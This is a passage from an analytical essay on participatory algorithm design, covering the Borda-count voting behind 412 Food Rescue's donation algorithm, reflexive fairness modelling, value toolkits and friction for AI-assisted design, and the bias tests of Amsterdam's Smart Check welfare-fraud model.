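When a donation arrives, each model ranks all available recipients. The algorithm combines the rankings with a Borda count, a voting rule that assigns points by rank. With m recipients, a model's first choice gets m − 1 points, its second gets m − 2, and so on down to zero for the last.

Suppose there are three recipients and five voters with equal weight. Three voters rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A.

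| Recipient | Points from the three voters | Points from the two voters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 |
| C | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

Under Borda, B gets the food, although three of the five voters think A should have it and A would win under majority rule. The outcome depends on the voting rule, and choosing a rule involves a value judgement. Majority rule favours the option that most people like best, even if everyone else puts it last, while Borda favours an option that is fairly high on everyone's list. Borda also treats every step in a ranking as equally large, so the result doesn't reflect whether the three voters who put B second thought it almost as good as A or much worse.

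B's victory also depends on C being available, which violates one of Arrow's conditions for combining rankings. If C is closed that day, A beats B by three points to two.

Lee and colleagues had a technical reason for using Borda, since the votes are predictions and some will be wrong. Kahng and colleagues proved that if one option is far enough ahead of another in people's true preferences, prediction errors are very unlikely to reverse their order under Borda, and the risk shrinks exponentially with the number of voters. They also proved that a large family of rules based on pairwise majorities lacks this protection. The proof for Borda assumes equally weighted voters, so it is less reassuring for 412 Food Rescue, where three people hold 46% of the vote. Borda's resistance to errors also does not show that passing over the majority's favourite is fair.

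Participants generally liked Borda. Some valued it for giving every recipient a score, and others called it democratic. But three participants struggled to think of an alternative, so their approval is weak evidence that they would prefer Borda to majority rule.

Voters can also manipulate a Borda count. If the three supporters of A pretend to rank B last, the totals become six for A, five for C and four for B, and A wins. Lee and colleagues considered this very unlikely in practice because each model votes on many unpredictable donations, and a false answer that helps a voter on one donation could hurt them on another. They had not tested this. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) found that some natural ways of combining preferences in machine learning can be unstable and encourage strategic behaviour.

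The algorithm shows a dispatcher the top 12 recipients, along with their Borda scores, their most important features and how each stakeholder group ranked them. The dispatcher then chooses which recipient gets the food.

### Fairer donations without longer journeys

The researchers ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared its first choices with the dispatchers' choices. The Gini index in the table measures inequality from 0, where every recipient gets the same number of donations, to 100, where one recipient gets them all.

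| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm improved equity without the longer journeys that the organisation had feared. The dispatchers' earlier choices had apparently depended more on which recipients they remembered than on a trade-off between equity and efficiency.

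The comparison somewhat favours the algorithm, because the simulation excluded recipients that were closed or did not take that type of food, but a real dispatcher also has to find a recipient who answers the phone and a volunteer who will make the trip. The comparison also cannot show that the voting was necessary. A simple formula written by one employee, with points for short distances, poverty and a long wait since the last donation, might have done equally well. Testing the algorithm against such a formula would have shown what a year of participation added to the allocations.

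### How taking part changed people's minds

Participation may have had more effect on people's attitudes. All the participants said that the organisation's openness and concern for fairness made them trust it and the algorithm more. Eight became more sympathetic towards 412 Food Rescue, some because they had found the decisions difficult themselves. One volunteer who had doubted that an algorithm could be useful "wholeheartedly" trusted it after seeing how the models worked.

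Another volunteer, however, trusted the organisation less after seeing the other groups' models. She learned that staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, the factors that mattered most to her. She still considered the algorithm fair. Her reaction seems as reasonable as the others', since she had learned something true about how the staff made decisions.

The staff also learned that some of them favoured mid-sized recipients and others large ones, although they all thought they were serving the same mission. They had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely. One employee suspected that staff had mostly been hearing from the people who complained. Reflective Design is meant to expose unnoticed assumptions like this one, and here the fitted models did so as a by-product.

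The evidence comes from interviews with a small group of volunteers who had worked with the researchers for months and may therefore have been unusually favorable to the project. It also covers only participants. A pantry worker who hears about the vote afterwards may not trust the algorithm any more than one designed without stakeholders.

### Does the model contain a person's values?

One employee favoured poorer areas when she wrote rules, but favoured short journeys when she compared pairs of recipients with the day's work in mind. She chose the model fitted to her comparisons because she considered travel time and the last donation most important in practice, though she liked that writing rules had made her think beyond operational concerns. A man from a recipient organisation chose his rules, even though they predicted only 76% of his answers and his fitted model predicted 90%. He thought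 policy should come from principles and did not trust his own case-by-case answers.

He chose the model that predicted his answers less accurately, but he was saying that those answers did not reflect what he believed. Measuring accuracy would not have shown this, so letting people inspect both models and choose between them was one of the best parts of the method.

People's answers also change. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. When nearly everyone agreed on a case, people hardly ever changed their answers. On controversial cases, they departed from their usual answer about 10–18% of the time, and more often when they found the decision hard. A model that always gives the same answer to such a question will therefore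 be wrong at least that often. Models fitted to the same person's answers from different sessions also made significantly different predictions. A model is therefore least reliable on close decisions, where a vote seems most useful.

Voting also limits people to the options they are given. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) examines San Francisco's school assignment system, in which families ranked schools and an algorithm tried to satisfy the rankings. The district voted to replace the system in 2018, partly because it had failed to reduce segregation. A council of African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, but a family cannot ask for a better local school by ranking the existing ones. Similarly, a pantry might turn down food because it has no fridge, but comparing recipients would not reveal that it needs one.

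The criticism applies less strongly to 412 Food Rescue in one respect, because its participants judged who should get donations that were usually not for them, whereas San Francisco's parents ranked schools for their own children. Robertson and Salehi accept that collecting preferences can build trust when stakeholders have fairly equal power and resources. When stakeholders are less equal, Robertson and Salehi recommend public discussion and a say for stakeholders over the system's design as well as its results. *Heterogeneous participation and allocation skews* (2025) adds that privileged people are more likely to take part in systems that allocate resources by preference, so even a well-designed vote can favour them.

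### What the food service uses now

412 Food Rescue later adopted a simpler tool. Food Rescue Hero (2024), whose software the organisation uses, introduced Suggested Nonprofits, a feature that gives dispatchers a ranked list of recipients. According to Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution*, the feature grew out of research with Min Kyung Lee, who led the WeBuildAI study. The software removes recipients that are closed or cannot take the food, then moves the others up the list if they are nearby or have not had a donation for a while. The non-profit does not mention a stakeholder vote in its account of the ranking.

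The feature also leaves out local food insecurity, because the available data do not cover every area where the software operates. Participants in the original study gave considerable weight to poverty and access to food. The new ranking can help a neglected recipient, but it does not account for whether that recipient serves a poor neighbourhood.

Ridge, who works for Food Rescue Hero, reports in *People over algorithms* that deliveries have doubled since the launch for the quarter of recipients that had received the fewest. Some of them might have received more anyway, since a site tends to do better after an unusually bad year. Ridge also argues that "it takes a human being to strike the balance" between efficiency and equity. The earlier project tried to let stakeholders strike that balance through their models, though it too left the final choice to a dispatcher.

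Keeping a set of personal models up to date may be too much work for many organisations. Practitioners interviewed for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) found that stakeholders' preferences and membership kept changing, and so did the best matching algorithm. Other food services have relied on experts. *Automating Food Drop* (2024) used mathematical analysis and experiments to choose an algorithm that matches rejected truckloads of food with food banks in Indiana.

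Lee's research group is still looking for ways to scale up the voting method, according to UT Austin's *Current Projects*. In a newer project on master's admissions, the group had participants build personal models from past decisions and then discuss them together. Participants used the models to explain their preferences and the circumstances behind them, which a ranking alone would not have revealed.

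## Reflection applied to models and to AI design tools

Some participants in the food-donation project noticed assumptions in their own judgement only after seeing it written out as a model. *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models* (Fish and Stark, 2021) argues that modellers should look for such assumptions deliberately, starting with their own.

Fish and Stark use "formal model" to mean any use of mathematics to describe, predict or decide something, which includes both CV-screening models and formulas for fairness. Computer scientists had produced many fairness formulas, and some critics wanted to keep formal models out of certain fields. Fish and Stark think a formula can help if modellers develop it for one setting and keep checking whether it still represents the value they care about.

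*QUINTA* (2025), a paper on responsible AI research, adopts a distinction between reflection, which is momentary, and reflexivity, in which researchers repeatedly examine their own part in the work.

Fish and Stark also take up a criticism of VSD from the design theorists JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves. These theorists think VSD separates identifying a value from applying it, as if the value's meaning were fixed before it is applied. They would instead treat a value as a hypothesis about a situation and test it through design. The cookie project's team had already come close to this when they rewrote their definition of informed consent after watching people use the browser.

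### Before, during and after modelling

Fish and Stark want the team to consider who is on it before anyone writes code. People the model will affect should normally speak for themselves. The team must then state its goal and, if that goal is equality, decide "equality of what, precisely?"

The most important decision at this stage is whether to build a model at all. Modellers should not build something without knowing its consequences, but they often cannot know them until they build it. Fish and Stark suggest that modellers at least state their goals in advance, because fairness is vague enough for a team to define whatever it ends up with as fair. If the goals plainly conflict with the means, the project should stop. They add that some technologies are so harmful in conception that careful design makes little difference.

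During modelling, the team decides what each variable stands for. A column for race can treat race as a fixed property of a person, an assumption Fish and Stark want designers to reject. A column for crime depends on what the record keepers chose to count. Adding more variables may not help, since even interactions between two people are very hard to model. Fish and Stark expect a simple, well-considered model to serve a value better than a complicated one.

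Afterwards, the team tests its assumptions as well as its predictions. It checks whether people game the system, whether they agreed to take part in a trial, and whether the setting has changed since the team built the model.

### Four values in a hiring model

Four "reflexive values" guide these checks. Fish and Stark illustrate one of them with a modeller who wants to support democratic equality, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's idea that people should have equal social standing. This modeller cannot just apply a statistic that compares how groups fare. Fish and Stark also discuss hiring software, which sorts people into categories to decide what they deserve.

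Suppose a firm wants its hiring model to support democratic equality and checks the model by comparing selection rates. The model selects 30 of 300 men and 10 of 100 women, which is 10% of each group, so it passes the check.

| Reflexive value | What the modellers check | What they might find at this firm |
|---|---|---|
| Value fidelity | Whether the mathematics represents the value as people live it in this setting | Equal rates are compatible with a workplace where men give all the orders |
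| Appropriate accuracy | Whether the data and stand-in measures fit reality, as well as the predictions | Past job offers stand in for ability, but also reflect interviewers' tastes |
| Value legibility | Whether the model leaves out effects that matter morally | Nothing in the model covers a rejected applicant's chance to answer back |
| Value contestation | Which disputed judgements the model contains, and who can challenge them | Managers alone defined a good employee |

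Under value legibility, modellers must address any effect the model leaves out, either by adding it to the model or by other means, such as giving rejected applicants reasons and a way to appeal.

The scheme is good at showing how little a passed fairness test can mean. It helps less in deciding when a model is good enough. Fish and Stark describe it as "largely value-agnostic", so a firm that cared only about cheap labour could follow every step. Like VSD, it therefore needs a moral premise from outside. Fish and Stark say the method needs pilot projects, and they report no trial of it.

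### Setting values beside harms

Product designers often choose a concept before any modeller is involved. Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition*, built a set of materials for that stage. It has three parts:

- A library explains eight things AI can do, such as detect, forecast and generate, with two examples of each.
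- Twenty-four cards each define a value and give prompts and examples. Fourteen cover values that a product might promote, and ten cover values that it should protect from harm.
- A map consists of a blank grid. Designers put one card on each axis and place their product ideas in the quadrants.

Designers using this toolkit, unlike those using VSD's Envisioning Cards, put values and harms side by side while considering a particular AI capability, so a conflict is hard to overlook.

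In the first test, 30 designers watched videos of an early version without using it. They rated its usefulness at 6.47 out of 7 but their likelihood of adopting it at 5.57. Twenty-six were reluctant to leave their usual software. Twenty-one objected to sliders for scoring each value, and one wanted to know the difference "between a 5 and a 6 on Trust". The team removed the sliders, moved everything into the online whiteboard FigJam, and added the map.

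Twelve designers then each spent about 45 minutes using the new version to invent an AI product that would either support students' well-being or help city residents feel connected. One had sketched a tool that suggested breaks when it detected stress. Placing the autonomy card next to the creativity support card made this designer see that the tool took the choice away from the student, and the designer restructured the whole concept. Another had planned a personalised neighbourhood feed for each resident. After using the map, this designer kept the personal feeds but added one that everybody would see.

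Eleven of the 12 came up with specific features only after using the cards. One, for instance, had wanted a system to feel trustworthy and, after using the card, proposed audit trails and user controls. Van de Poel's hierarchy describes the same move from value to requirement.

Researchers observed these changes during the sessions, but it is unclear how much of the change the toolkit caused. Nobody did the same task with the Envisioning Cards or a blank page. The participants also had to explain their thinking to a researcher as they worked, which can itself make people reconsider.

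Designers who saw the harm cards in the first ten minutes averaged 3.26 substantial revisions, against 1.84 for those who saw them later. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues take this as evidence for raising harms early. However, the early group had more time left to revise, and the researchers did not assign people to the groups. Also, no group of 12 or fewer people can average 3.26 or 1.84 if each person makes a whole number of revisions, so the figures either contain an error or come from some further calculation.

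Both briefs were for an AI-enabled solution, which left little room for Fish and Stark's question of whether to build one. No students or residents took part to represent those groups, unless a designer happened to belong to one. The toolkit does not deal with training data, where much of the bias in a model may originate. Nobody built the products, so the study cannot show that the revised ideas would do less harm.

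### Suggestions that seem to match one's values

The toolkit contains no AI assistant because its makers feared that designers would let it make the judgements the toolkit was meant to help them practise. A companion study, *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues, 2026), gives some support to that fear. It asked 18 designers to invent an AI product that would help designers in their work. Each chose one value from a list of ten, then had 20 minutes to develop an idea with ChatGPT or another generative tool of their choice.

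In 13 of the 18 sessions, the researchers saw designers accept early suggestions that sounded technically expert and appeared to fit the chosen value. One designer said the ideas "seemed pretty solid and related to my chosen value", and used them as a starting point. This designer realised only later that they had considered few alternatives and had let one AI define the possibilities for another.

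This finding is important for VSD because of the match with a stated value. Naming the value at the start may have let through proposals that were only described as serving it, since a chatbot that has just read the word "efficiency" can easily describe whatever it proposes as efficient. A designer might expect a named value to filter out such proposals.

Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues attribute the acceptance to this combination of technical authority and apparent agreement, not to time pressure. Their study cannot separate these explanations because all participants had only 20 minutes and worked with AI. A better test would give designers the same suggestions with and without the language of their chosen value and compare how many they accept.

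The designers' choice of value is similarly hard to interpret. Most picked efficiency, which the researchers link to the AI tools the designers routinely use. But the task was to help designers do their jobs, and one participant chose efficiency because of tight deadlines at their studio, which seems a sufficient reason without any influence from AI.

The sketches are more persuasive. Labelling a project with a value did not ensure that the design supported it. One concept for sustainability would continuously analyse products and predict their environmental effects, but the sketch did not address the computing this would need. A concept for autonomy had software check designers' decisions against a standard, with no visible way to overrule the software.

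Sixteen of the 18 designers had trouble turning their value into concrete ideas, yet several could spot a bad suggestion without being able to describe a good one. One rejected a feature for creating "the appearance of choice without real agency". These results favour methods that start from possible harms. The cards partly do this, and Wittkower's search for disaffordances does it more directly.

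The AI tools also helped some people think. While repeatedly rewriting prompts, a designer who had chosen creativity worked out that by creativity they meant the ability to connect distant ideas. Others avoided accepting suggestions too early by making themselves pause first. Several researchers have proposed building such pauses into the software.

### The argument for friction

In this debate, friction means a deliberate obstacle that makes a person stop, think or contribute before continuing. *AI as Friction for Reflection Support in Ideation* (Koch, Liao and Casiez, 2026) argues for it on the grounds that designers work out their reasons as they accept some ideas and reject others. They need those reasons later, especially in a group, because a sticky note shows what an idea is but not why anyone proposed it. A generative tool produces finished candidates in bulk and makes rejecting one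 as easy as accepting it, so a designer can get through dozens without forming any reasons.

Koch and colleagues propose that the AI interrupt the designer. It might ask why the designer is deleting an idea, show a counterexample instead of another variation, or generate nothing until the designer commits to a direction. It could also return loose pieces for the designer to assemble. They call these mechanisms sketches and have not measured their effects.

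This proposal is in tension with the companion study. If designers defer to an AI that sounds expert, they may also defer to its counterexamples. Asking designers why they are deleting something seems safer, because they have to supply the answer.

*What We Risk Losing When Creating Gets Easy* (Saharan, Saharan and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on how people acquire judgement. A designer who draws a layout, dislikes it and draws it again gradually learns to see what works. Getting a finished layout from a model removes many of those small decisions. The paper recommends that people keep weighing when to use generative AI and when to refuse it, and connects this to Agre's critical technical practice.

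They include a debate about this between two invented characters. The Enthusiast argues that older tools also shaped people's work, that AI lets people with little technical skill make things, and that a disappointing result forces users to clarify what they want. The Skeptic replies that users learn about their work from some kinds of resistance, but learn only how to manage the system from others. This distinction is useful, and experiments on friction partly support it.

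### What friction did in experiments

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write short paragraphs under eight conditions. After each, participants rated how strongly they felt the writing was their own.

| Condition | What the writer had to do | Ownership, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | Nothing extra | 2.00 |
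| Hold Reveal | Hold down four keys to see the reply | 3.00 |
| User Echo | Draft an answer before seeing the reply | 3.04 |
| Timer Lockout | Reopen the reply every 15 seconds | 3.21 |
| Less is More | Work with one sentence per reply | 3.38 |
| Think Multiplier | Write at least 20 words for a reply about half as long | 3.92 |
| Elenchus | Respond to questions, as the chatbot gave no answers | 4.25 |
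| No AI | Write alone | 4.71 |

Every kind of friction increased ownership compared with the ordinary chatbot, and most helped people remember what they had written. On a scale from 0 to 1, recall averaged 0.38 with the ordinary chatbot and about 0.78 with Elenchus. But every kind also increased workload, frustration and the time people took.

People who wrote alone had the highest ownership and the best recall, at 0.88, and on average they finished faster than under any of the six frictions. If the aim is for people to think for themselves and remember the result, writing without the chatbot worked better than adding friction to it. However, the topics required no outside knowledge, so the AI could offer little that participants lacked, and Chen and Gero did not measure the quality of the writing.

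The Skeptic's distinction helps explain the complaints. Some participants found the questions in Elenchus useful for developing an argument. One participant who used the timer was preoccupied with "how to deal with this sudden loss of info". Others looked for ways around the obstacles. One person reached the minimum length in Think Multiplier by adding strings of repeated letters, and another did so by pasting in the chatbot's earlier text. The cookie team had met a similar problem with constant requests for consent.

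*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) tested a gentler obstacle with 398 people, who each wrote an essay about the four-day working week. In one group, the chatbot began as a tutor and would write text only after the person's own draft contained a position and an argument for it. A second group had the same tutor, but it would write text after a delay copied from someone in the first group, whatever the person had done by then. Comparing these two groups separates the effect of contributing from the effect of waiting. A third group had an ordinary chatbot throughout, and a fourth had no AI.

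Everyone then checked eight AI-written passages for errors without using AI. People who had to contribute first took longer on the essay than those with the ordinary chatbot but spent less time checking, and their total time was not significantly different. They also checked faster than the group with the copied delay. They were about as accurate at finding errors and better at identifying the type of each error.

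So requiring a contribution appears to have a benefit that waiting does not, mostly in speed. The evidence is limited because Su and colleagues recruited the delayed group later instead of assigning people to all four groups at random, so that group may have differed from the others in other ways.

### Who should have to slow down?

Friction has drawbacks even when it works, and the right amount depends on the situation. Zhi and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Su and colleagues, found that early access to a language model helped people's critical thinking when they were short of time but could impair it when they had enough. A fixed obstacle would therefore hurt some of the people it is meant to help. The envisioning toolkit's makers also accept that its interruptions may burden teams with tight schedules.

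Designers also differ in how they react to AI ideas that are harder to take in. Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026), in *Drag or Traction*, gave six designers AI ideas with every second word missing, ideas that appeared slowly, and ideas written as cryptic metaphors. One designer compared the metaphors to a "mini-game" and another found them liberating. A third, who had copied the AI's ideas word for word when nothing prevented it, rejected all three versions as annoying.

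Kocaballi and colleagues suspect that the people who rely most on AI are the least willing to accept friction. Six participants are too few to establish this, and all of them went through the conditions in the same order, so tiredness may explain some of the dislike of the metaphors, which came last. If they are right, a voluntary tool will mostly attract designers who already reflect, while a compulsory one will annoy the rest and encourage workarounds. Kocaballi and colleagues recommend explaining what the friction is for and letting people turn it off, but the designer who copied everything would probably turn it off immediately.

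## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare-fraud model

People who apply for welfare cannot opt out of the software that officials use to check them. The Dutch childcare benefits affair showed how much damage such software can do. In 2019 it emerged that the national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families went into debt, some fell into poverty, and the entire government resigned in 2021, as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts.

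### Ten rules for designers

In the same year, a team from three universities and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights produced a handbook on non-discrimination by design for the interior ministry. *Non-discriminatie by design*, the research report behind the handbook by van der Sloot, Keymolen and colleagues, starts from the view that the country's existing detailed equality laws and many AI guidelines had too little effect on the people who build systems. Lawyers and policymakers often write guidelines in language that engineers find hard to follow, and do not explain what a legal principle means for a particular design choice. The law also looks mainly at decisions and the grounds for them, whereas developers can do most to prevent discrimination earlier.

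The handbook has ten rules, which Tilburg University's *Handbook on non-discriminating algorithms* summarises. They cover a project from the first idea to daily use:

- Before building a model, an organisation should involve the people it will affect and find out whether it could reach its goal without an algorithm. It should also decide what would count as success and how much error is acceptable.
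- During development, the team should check that the data are complete, balanced and up to date. It should look for indirect bias as well as direct use of traits such as religion or age, and ask whether there is a good reason for any difference between groups.
- Once the system is running, a person should check whether its output makes sense, and the organisation should keep monitoring it. Outside experts should do the evaluation, because an organisation that has invested money and prestige in a system is rarely neutral about it. If the system has missed its targets after a year, the organisation should normally stop using it.
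- Throughout, the team should document its decisions in a form that citizens and auditors can understand.

The advice to consider doing without an algorithm means that the organisation has to show why it needs one at all. Algorithms judge people by the characteristics of groups, so using one always brings a risk of bias.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

The rule about indirect bias comes from the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination in Dutch and EU law. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a report from Eindhoven University of Technology for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, explains this distinction. Direct discrimination means treating someone differently from others in a comparable situation because of a protected trait, such as nationality, sex or religion. A fraud model that used nationality as a feature would normally do this. The law allows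 only a few exceptions, such as measures to reduce a disadvantage that women or ethnic minorities already face.

Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. Suppose a city investigates every applicant who has had more than three addresses in two years. The rule does not mention nationality, but recent migrants may move more often than other people. If they do, the city has to show four things:

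- The rule has a legitimate aim, such as paying benefits only to people who are entitled to them.
- The rule is suitable, because it actually helps to achieve that aim.
- The rule is necessary, because no reasonable alternative would do less harm.
- The benefit is in proportion to the harm.

The rule would not be suitable if applications picked at random contained just as many errors as those it selected, and the city would then be discriminating whatever its intentions. Nor would the rule be necessary if a phone call about the addresses worked almost as well as an investigation. The city could not defend the rule by saying that most people it investigated kept their benefits, because the law treats a selective check as a disadvantage in itself.

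Leaving protected traits out of a model is usually enough to avoid direct discrimination, but not indirect discrimination, because other features can act as proxies for those traits. In an example from the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a school removes nationality from its admissions model but still rejects almost all foreign applicants, because postcodes largely indicate nationality.

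### What Smart Check was meant to do

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. Much of what is known about it comes from an investigation by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave them the code and several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests on the real data and sent back totals. In *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports sets out the results and admits that this arrangement required some trust. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures, though the main findings stayed the same.

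Until 2007, the city visited every welfare applicant at home. By 2019, a caseworker read each application and could send it to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city and a former fraud investigator.

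Smart Check was supposed to take over from caseworkers in choosing whom to investigate. Officials wanted to run fewer investigations, find real problems in a higher share of them, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. They also thought it would help applicants who made mistakes, who might otherwise receive money they were not entitled to and later have to pay it back. One city document projected that each year the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million.

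The model could not reject anyone. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register (a public list of government algorithms), one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the decision. Staff were also trained not to trust the model too much.

Smart Check used 15 features, including income, assets, housing, earlier applications for benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that calculates a contribution for each feature, and sometimes for pairs of features, and adds them up. An official could therefore see how much the number of addresses raised a particular score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

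The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so the data covered only people whom someone had already selected, as did the hiring records in the CV-screening study. More than half of these cases carried the label "investigation-worthy", although the ordinary process flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation. An explainable model helps officials see that having had many addresses raises a person's score, but not whether earlier caseworkers were right to find this suspicious.

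### Three definitions of fairness

To test for bias, the city had to decide what it meant to treat groups equally. Three common definitions are:

- **Equal selection rates:** the model flags the same share of each group.
- **Equal false positive rates:** among people whose applications do not warrant investigation, the model flags the same share of each group.
- **Equal precision:** among the people the model flags, the same share of each group really does warrant investigation.

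A model usually cannot satisfy all three at once. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and the share of applications that warrant investigation, called the base rate, is 20% in group A and 40% in group B. In both groups, the model catches 60% of the applications that warrant investigation, and its precision is 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that warrant investigation | 200 | 400 |
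| Correct flags | 120 | 240 |
| Wrong flags | 80 | 160 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 40% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 80 of 800, or 10% | 160 of 600, or about 27% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but an innocent person in group B is nearly three times as likely to be investigated as one in the other group.

The general relationship is

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR,

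where FPR is the false positive rate, p is the base rate, PPV is precision, and TPR is the share of true cases that the model catches. To derive it, start with a group of N people. The model correctly flags p × TPR × N of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − p) × N people who do not warrant investigation gives the false positive rate.

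If precision and the share of cases caught are the same in both groups, only p/(1 − p) can differ. It is 0.25 for group A and 0.67 for group B, so the false positive rates differ too. A city could lower group B's false positive rate to 10% without changing precision, but the model would then catch only 90 of the group's 400 cases instead of 240. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the model never flags anyone wrongly. The dispute over COMPAS, the American tool for predicting reoffending, arose from the same conflict.

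Amsterdam chose a fourth measure, the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the total number in the group. In the example, it is 8% for group A and 16% for group B. Officials chose it because unjustified investigations harm people, and they wanted to spread that burden evenly. They thought precision had more to do with the model's efficiency than with its effect on vulnerable groups.

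This measure protects groups better than it protects individuals. If groups A and B each had 1,000 people and a false positive share of 8%, the model would wrongly flag 80 people in each group. But if 800 people in group A and 600 in group B had done nothing wrong, an innocent person's risk of being flagged would be 10% in group A and 13% in group B.

### What the first tests found

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

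| Measure | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The model disadvantaged people without Dutch citizenship on the first three measures, but Dutch citizens on the fourth, because flags against Dutch citizens were more likely to be mistaken. Someone could therefore have defended the model by reporting only the fourth measure.

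The figures also imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others in these data counted as worth investigating. The figures alone cannot show how much of that difference came from the applications and how much from the people who judged them.

The gap was wider for people with non-Western nationalities, whom the model wrongly flagged at almost twice the rate of people with Western ones. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

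Unusually, the city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes. Caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others, the opposite of the model's pattern. The measurement was useful because a biased model may still be an improvement if the people it replaces are more biased. Here the model was more biased overall, and against different groups.

### Reweighting the training data

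The team knew the city would cancel the project if the bias remained, so it changed how much each past case counted in training. Among the investigation-worthy cases, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the other cases, it did the reverse.

Suppose, for example, that the training data contain 100 people with Western nationalities, 40 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 with non-Western nationalities, 60 of them investigation-worthy. Weighting counts each of the 40 as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83, so both groups have 50 investigation-worthy people in the weighted data. The remaining 60 Western cases count as 0.83 each and the remaining 40 non-Western cases as 1.25, so those totals match too. A model trained on these data should be much less likely to treat features associated with nationality as signs of a problem.

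In the city's tests, reweighting made the false positive share almost the same for Western and non-Western nationalities, and the model was about 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In the Algorithm Register, the city reported that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive trait.

But the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants became substantially larger. The original model had also been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and reweighting made that worse. The city had not noticed because it did not check whether applicants had children.

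Lighthouse Reports overstates the formula when it calls it mathematically guaranteed that reducing one kind of bias will increase another. Better information can reduce several gaps at once. A perfect model, for example, would have flagged 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others, which would have cut the gap in selection rates from 18 points to 13 and removed the gaps in precision and false positives. Reweighting adds no information about applicants, so it mostly redistributes the errors.

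Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, pointed out that balancing the results for migrants as a whole would not guarantee fairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in a certain district. He said such biases would be hard to detect. The Gender Shades study found this kind of hidden gap in face analysis. The totals that Amsterdam gave the journalists cover one trait at a time, so they cannot show whether Smart Check had such a gap.

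### The live pilot

The city then used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. This time, a flag could lead to an investigation.

| Stage | Nationality with more wrong flags | Sex with more wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model in testing | Roughly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

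In the pilot, the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Applicants with children also had a higher risk. The model was meant to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, and Lighthouse Reports found that it was hardly better than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved investigation.

The threshold was probably part of the problem. If a model flags half of the applications that warrant investigation and 30% of those that don't, its precision depends on how many applications warrant investigation. Precision is about 63% when half of them do, as in the training data, but 11% when only 7% do. The city could have raised the threshold to flag fewer people, but the threshold would not explain why the bias had changed direction. Reweighting may have overcorrected, or the new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones.

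The City of Amsterdam describes the same pilot differently. According to its project overview, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts of performance are hard to reconcile. Lighthouse Reports states that the model completely replaced the old screening during the pilot, which left no caseworkers' decisions from the same months to compare it with.

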